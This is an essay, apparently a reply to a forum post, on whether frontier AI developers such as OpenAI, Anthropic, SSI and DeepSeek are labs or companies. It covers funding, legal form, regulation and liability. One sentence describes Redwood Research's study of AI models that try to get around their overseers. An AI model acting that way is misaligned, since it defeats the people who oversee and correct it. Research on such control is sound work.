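Three of the four features cannot rule a company out as a laboratory on their own, because research institutions have had them too. Menlo Park had investors, Harvard has lobbyists, and CERN spent billions on a collider. The product test also has a partial exception. The MIT Media Lab published Scratch, a free programming tool for children, which had tens of millions of registered users by the time it moved to a separate foundation in 2019, but earned almost nothing. No research laboratory seems ever to have sold software to hundreds of millions of people for billions of dollars, so the argument depends mostly on the product test.

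Sawyer could reply that the argument rests on scale and on the combination of features. A few exceptions don't hurt that version much, because it only needs each feature to be commoner among companies than among laboratories. In terms of odds,

odds that it is a company = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃ × *L*₄

where each *L* is how many times commoner one feature is among companies. If every *L* were 5, the four together would multiply the odds by 625. But the formula only works if the features are independent, and here they mostly aren't. A developer that sells a product this expensive to build needs investors and computing capacity, and it soon attracts the attention of legislators. If one cause produces all four features, the true multiplier is much closer to 5. So the four tests are really one and a bit, and the one is whether the organisation runs a large business.

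The post's conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing can be both a company and a laboratory. Bell Telephone Laboratories, a corporation with its own president, was both. Without that assumption, the premises show that OpenAI is a company, which nobody disputes, but not that it isn't a laboratory.

It is fair to say that Alphabet contains a laboratory, because Google DeepMind is a distinct unit with its own management. That description fits OpenAI less well, because research and development made up most of its operating costs (57%) in the first quarter of 2026.

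### Companies with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has investors but no customers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. In 2025, SSI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion without any revenue or product, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Its total funding had reached $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That would have paid for Bell Labs at its 1975 size for nearly two years.

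Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that Nvidia took a substantial stake in July and that SSI expected the money to increase its compute tenfold within a year. Dina calls SSI "a lab with no product". In August an investor said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, but SSI appears not to have released one by early December.

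SSI therefore fails the product test, and it has raised billions rather than tens of billions. By sawyer's list it looks like a laboratory. But 机器之心 also notes that SSI published no research in its first two years, and that for a long time its website held little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. It is very hard for an outsider to tell a laboratory that sells and publishes nothing from a start-up that hasn't finished its first product. SSI describes itself as a company with one goal and one product, which suggests that it is a start-up.

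Many biotechnology companies also do research for years before they have a product to sell. Moderna, founded in 2010, raised about $600 million in its 2018 public offering and had no product on the market until its Covid vaccine in December 2020. For ten years it did research with investors' money, and people called it a biotech company throughout. If Moderna wasn't a laboratory in 2018, a lack of sales doesn't make SSI a laboratory either.

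DeepSeek, a Chinese developer based in Hangzhou, used to be a purer case. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money for about three years, until June 2026. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a post-money valuation of about 400 billion yuan. Liang personally supplied some 20 billion yuan of this, so the other investors paid about 30 billion yuan for 7.5% of the company, which gives them very little say.

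According to an unnamed source of Jiang's, Liang told investors at a meeting before the deal that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make AI models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. DeepSeek's behaviour fits this claim fairly well, though founders do say such things to investors. It gives its main models away for anyone to run and charges low prices for access to its own copies. Its chatbot is free and topped Apple's American download chart in January 2025. DeepSeek shows that a developer can reach a very large number of people without making revenue its main aim, at least while its founder is rich enough to pay for much of its work.

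### Drug companies

Drug companies pass most of sawyer's tests and spend heavily on science. The American company Merck spent $17.9 billion on research and development in 2024, or 28% of its sales, about the same share as Meta. The American drug industry also spends more on federal lobbying than any other industry. Yet people call Merck a pharmaceutical company. Sawyer made the same comparison in a reply to a reader, noting that drug companies may have biosafety laboratories on their premises, but nobody calls them "frontier medicine labs".

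A drug company is a better comparison than Facebook or Amazon, because it depends on research as completely as an AI developer does. When the patent on a drug runs out, cheaper copies take most of its sales, so the company needs a new drug. An AI model loses its value even sooner, once a better model appears.

There are two differences, however. Merck's customers buy a pill that has long since left the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's customers use the same model that its researchers are studying. And Merck sold drugs for decades before it opened a large research laboratory in New Jersey in 1933, while OpenAI and DeepMind started with research and added products later. The order in which things happened probably explains the difference in names better than any current figure does. (Names are a poor guide anyway. Abbott Laboratories sold about $42 billion of medical devices, tests, baby formula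 and medicines in 2024 and spent only about 7% of that on research and development.)

### Nonprofits that do research

METR and Redwood Research are on sawyer's list of true AI labs. METR measures what AI models can do, for example by timing how long skilled people take to do tasks that the models complete. Redwood studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around its overseers. Both are funded mostly by donations, and METR says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations.

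Few people call either of them a lab. Journalists usually write "nonprofit" or "research group", and use "lab" for the companies whose models METR tests. In AI, the word has come to mean an organisation that trains its own large models.

That usage covers Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, which is probably the only organisation here that everyone would call an AI lab. Ai2 has never had the money to train a model near the frontier.

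### Trying to make money

A TechCrunch article from January 2026, Russell Brandom's *A new test for AI labs: Are you even trying to make money?*, offers a half-joking scale for companies that train their own models. It measures ambition and ignores success:

| Level | What the company has |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Millions of dollars coming in every day |
| 4 | A detailed plan to become extremely rich |
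| 3 | Promising product ideas that it will reveal later |
| 2 | The outline of a plan |
| 1 | No apparent interest in money |

Brandom puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini at level 5, which they easily meet. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $184 million a day and OpenAI about $109 million. Brandom puts SSI at level 1 but says it could climb several levels quickly if its research went very well or very badly. SSI is probably at level 2 or 3 now, because its investors have talked about a first model.

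DeepSeek is hard to place, but level 2 or 3 seems about right. It has had paying customers for years, which suggests a high level, but the scale measures intentions, and Liang's stated intentions belong near the bottom. Ai2 would always be at level 1 because it is a charity. METR doesn't train frontier models, so the scale doesn't apply to it.

Unlike sawyer's argument, the scale reflects that commercial ambition comes in degrees and that a company can move from one end to the other in a few years, as OpenAI did. It can't settle whether "lab" is the right word, though, because Brandom calls the companies at every level labs. If the scale covered drug companies, Merck would also be at level 5, and Moderna in 2018 would have been at level 4.

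### Paperwork, money or work

Elon Musk has proposed a much simpler test, which is to look at the developers' incorporation documents. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, in remarks that a reader quoted under sawyer's post, Musk said the developers were "not labs" and described a lab as "a sort of quasi-communist thing at universities". He applied this to his own company too, correcting a host who asked how xAI's business would compare with that of "other labs".

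The table applies three criteria: an organisation's legal form, where most of its money comes from, and what most of its work consists of. The main advantage of legal form is that it is easy to check.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main source of money | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Company | Customers and investors, about half each | Research and development, by share of costs |
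| Anthropic | Company | Customers | Unclear, since its accounts don't split compute |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a company | Alphabet | Research and building Gemini |
| SSI | Company | Investors | Research |
| DeepSeek | Company | Its founder, his hedge fund and recent investors | Research, with some sales |
| Merck | Company | Customers | Developing, making and selling drugs |
| METR and Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Donors | Research |
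| Ai2 | Nonprofit | Donors and grants | Research |
| Bell Labs, 1975 | Company | AT&T's companies | Engineering and research |

All three criteria make Merck a company and the nonprofits laboratories. They disagree about almost everything else in the table.

Classifying laboratories by legal form produces the strangest results. Under Musk's rule, Bell Labs would never have been a laboratory, and Los Alamos wouldn't be one either, because the contractor that runs it for the government is a limited liability company. OpenAI would have stopped being a laboratory in March 2019, when most of its staff moved from the nonprofit into a company and continued the same research. The rule doesn't help classify CERN, which is neither a university nor a company.

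The source of money is a better criterion. It separates organisations that have to please customers from those that have to please a parent company, a government or a donor, and this affects what researchers get to work on. It classifies Anthropic as a company and Google DeepMind and Bell Labs as laboratories, roughly as a historian would. It is harder to apply to organisations funded by investors, who pay all of SSI's costs and about half of OpenAI's, and who also paid for Edison's experiments. Investors are more patient than customers and will wait years for a return, but they do want one eventually, which donors don't. Whether SSI counts as a laboratory depends on whether investors' patience or their desire for a return matters more.

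Main activity is the criterion closest to what people ordinarily mean by a laboratory, and the one most favourable to the developers. Most of OpenAI's research and development very likely goes into its next product, and critics can object to counting it. But Bell Labs also spent most of its budget on engineering for AT&T. Anyone who accepts Bell Labs as a laboratory because of its activity is counting product development, and so must also count OpenAI's research spending. The alternative is a strict definition that excludes both.

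Unlike OpenAI, Bell Labs left the selling to others. OpenAI's hiring suggests that sales will become a larger part of its work, so applying the activity criterion may lead to a different conclusion in a few years. That might already be true of Anthropic, but the company does not publish enough to check.

The classification therefore depends on the criterion, and the figures don't establish which criterion is right. But on this evidence, it isn't reasonable to call OpenAI or Anthropic simply a lab with a business on the side, or to say that the research is only marketing.

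### What readers said about the word

Several people who replied to sawyer accepted most of the facts but still wanted to keep the word "labs". JP Addison wrote that it tells listeners the subject is companies that develop frontier models, rather than companies like Palantir, a data analysis firm that also markets itself as an AI company. Matthew Barnett made a similar point about firms that build tools on top of other companies' models. Almost any software company can now call itself an AI company, so sawyer's proposed replacement is too broad.

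Sawyer answered that "AI bananas" would do just as well if the only purpose were to tell these companies apart. Barnett replied that "lab" has momentum that "bananas" lacks, and that a major part of the companies' work is scientific experimentation. Barnett is right that the word isn't arbitrary. But the need to single out these companies is a reason to have some special name for them, which doesn't have to be "lab". "Frontier AI company", which sawyer suggests in a footnote, is a few syllables longer but makes the same distinction. LessWrong's editors reached the same compromise when they renamed their topic page.

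The post attributes the label to "marketing and historical accident". A reader called calebp objected that for their first few years OpenAI and DeepMind mostly did blue-sky research with few obvious commercial uses, such as training neural networks to play video games, whereas Facebook and Amazon earned revenue almost from the beginning. On that view, the label was about as reasonable as it was for Bell Labs. Sawyer agreed that both "started out as labs" and conceded that "accident" was the wrong word, which changes the claim to one about when they stopped being labs. The objection applies less clearly to Anthropic, which took investors' money from the start and had a product after two years.

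The remaining disagreement is about what "lab" suggests to people outside the field. Sawyer thinks it makes the companies sound harmless. Kat Woods, another reader, thought it could instead bring to mind mad scientists and things that escape. Sawyer replied that nuclear weapons and biosafety laboratories have a healthy reputation for being dangerous, but "computer labs" don't. Sawyer would have more sympathy for the word if governments regulated or ran the developers. The word may also suggest little to outsiders. One reader avoided it because people outside the field don't know what an AI lab is.

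These are guesses about psychology, and a survey could test them. David Moss, who runs surveys for the research group Rethink Priorities, made the same point in a comment on the post. He expected "labs" to make people rate the companies as more responsible and safer, but added that intuitions about such things aren't very reliable. No published survey seems to have tested this. The nearest evidence is a 2022 study by Markus Langer and colleagues, *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, which found that the name given to a decision-making system changed how complex people thought it was and how much they trusted it. The study compared names for software rather than companies, so it shows only that labels in this area can matter.

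The experiment would be simple. Half of the participants would read a short passage about "AI labs" and half the same passage about "AI companies", and everyone would then say whether they trust the organisations to handle risks responsibly. Suppose about 50% say yes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between the groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

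*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

people. For a difference of five percentage points, that is roughly 1,570 in each group, which an ordinary online survey can manage. Until somebody runs one, the claim that the word makes these companies sound harmless is plausible and unproven.

### Where the name matters in law

Most laws on frontier AI do not use the word "laboratory", and a company cannot avoid California's SB 53 or the European Union's AI Act by calling itself one. SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a model using more computing power than a set threshold, and the AI Act refers to "providers".

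The distinction between commercial and research work matters in both the AI Act and SB 53. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption depends on a model's purpose, not its developer, and a model that OpenAI sells can't qualify. SB 53's revenue threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so it sensibly counts Alphabet's sales when applied to Google DeepMind. A commercial test is a reasonable way to protect small firms, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous models. For example, SSI has no revenue, so it would escape SB 53's strictest duties however capable its first model turned out to be.

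### Does profit weaken self-governance?

The word "lab" matters largely because people may trust a lab to govern itself when they wouldn't trust a corporation to do so. Developers publish safety policies describing the tests and safeguards they will apply to more capable models. They also employ staff who work on how governments should regulate AI, most of whom would be called lobbyists if they did similar work in the oil industry.

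The argument that such efforts will fail starts from the enormous amounts of compute needed to stay at the frontier. Investors and cloud providers pay for it and expect a return, so they will favour a developer that pursues profit over one that gives it up for safety. On this argument, the developers that remain at the frontier will behave like ordinary profit-seeking companies, whatever their founders intended, and will keep their unusual boards and voluntary policies only until these become expensive.

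The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and the computing capacity could go elsewhere.

The strength of the argument depends partly on whether money for compute always comes with a demand for profit. DeepSeek's founder has funded much of its work, and SSI's investors have waited more than two years for a product. These exceptions are limited, since DeepSeek's models trail the leaders by some months and SSI hasn't released one. Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders, but the company still has to pay its computing bills, which probably put more pressure on it than any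 shareholder could.

Profit and safety also overlap. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't make things up, so much safety work improves the product. The two conflict mainly when safety means delay, or accepting a rule that reduces sales.

SB 53 has made self-governance slightly less voluntary by requiring large developers in California to follow the safety plans they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They can still change the plans if they publish and explain the changes. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes, so the fine is a weaker deterrent than the embarrassment of a violation.

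### Public ownership and liability

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose removing the profit motive. They argue that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give away models nearly as good. If investors conclude that such a business can't be profitable, they say, the government should take over the companies as they fail and split each one in two, running the research like a national laboratory and the data centres like a public water or electricity supplier. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

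They expect that public models would be open to inspection, that no advertiser could influence the models' answers, and that the country wouldn't pay for several competing training runs that produce much the same thing. Executives and investors would get no special payout, and researchers would move to civil service pay.

Readers of Schneier's blog mostly disliked the idea. Some thought taxpayers would be rescuing a bad investment and private buyers would pick up anything valuable. Others didn't trust the current administration, or any government, with control of the models. One reader replied that this reaction was peculiarly American, since other countries run large public enterprises successfully.

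Cost is a more basic problem. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research budget at $200 billion. In the third quarter, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss alone was running at about $44 billion a year, or 22% of that budget. A public owner could spend much less by training fewer models and paying lower salaries, but it might then fall behind private rivals and lose the companies' researchers. The proposal also depends on investors rejecting both companies, but in November they bought Anthropic's shares in the largest public offering in history.

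An essay by Schneier and Sanders bears on whether these companies should be called labs. They describe OpenAI and Anthropic as "corporate behemoths" but also refer to them as labs. Nationalisation would make the research half of each company a laboratory by any of the three criteria, but the data centres would still charge for their services.

Legal liability is a less drastic remedy that leaves the companies in private hands. Under the usual negligence rule, an injured person has to show that a company was careless, but under strict liability the company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push developers into their customers' lines of business. A developer that has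 to pay for a customer's misuse of its model may prefer to do the customer's job itself, where it has more control.

One reason it might not work is that a company can't pay out more than it has. For harm *H* with probability *p*, a company with assets *A* expects to pay

*p* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*).

Ordinary accidents cause less damage (*H*) than the company could pay for, so it has good reason to prevent them. But if a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, a company with $250 billion could pay for only a fortieth of the damage. Strict liability is therefore weakest against the disasters that worry AI safety researchers most, unless the law also requires insurance.

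### What the companies say

The developers reply that revenue makes safety work possible. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that many serious problems will appear only in very capable models, so studying them requires access to such models, which are expensive. A company at the frontier can also influence industry practice and legislation in ways a small nonprofit can't. OpenAI has made similar arguments since it released its first product.

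The part of the argument about access is fairly convincing. METR and Redwood Research do useful work on models that other organisations paid to train, and Ai2 has no frontier model to study. But the argument justifies only as much commerce as safety research needs. Neither company publishes what it spends on safety, so outsiders can't tell whether revenue pays for safety research or mostly for the next, more capable model.

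Anthropic's attempts to influence legislation can now be judged on specific proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five things that AI legislation should include and lists steps Anthropic had already taken by itself. Amodei asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training runs. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

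A company seeking only profit would be unlikely to volunteer for that delay on its own, since competitors would take its customers in the meantime. It would lose far less if a law delayed everyone. Amodei's request is therefore compatible with both sincere concern and commercial self-interest. By making it, he also concedes a good part of the critics' case, because a company that could safely rely on its own restraint would have less need to ask for a law.
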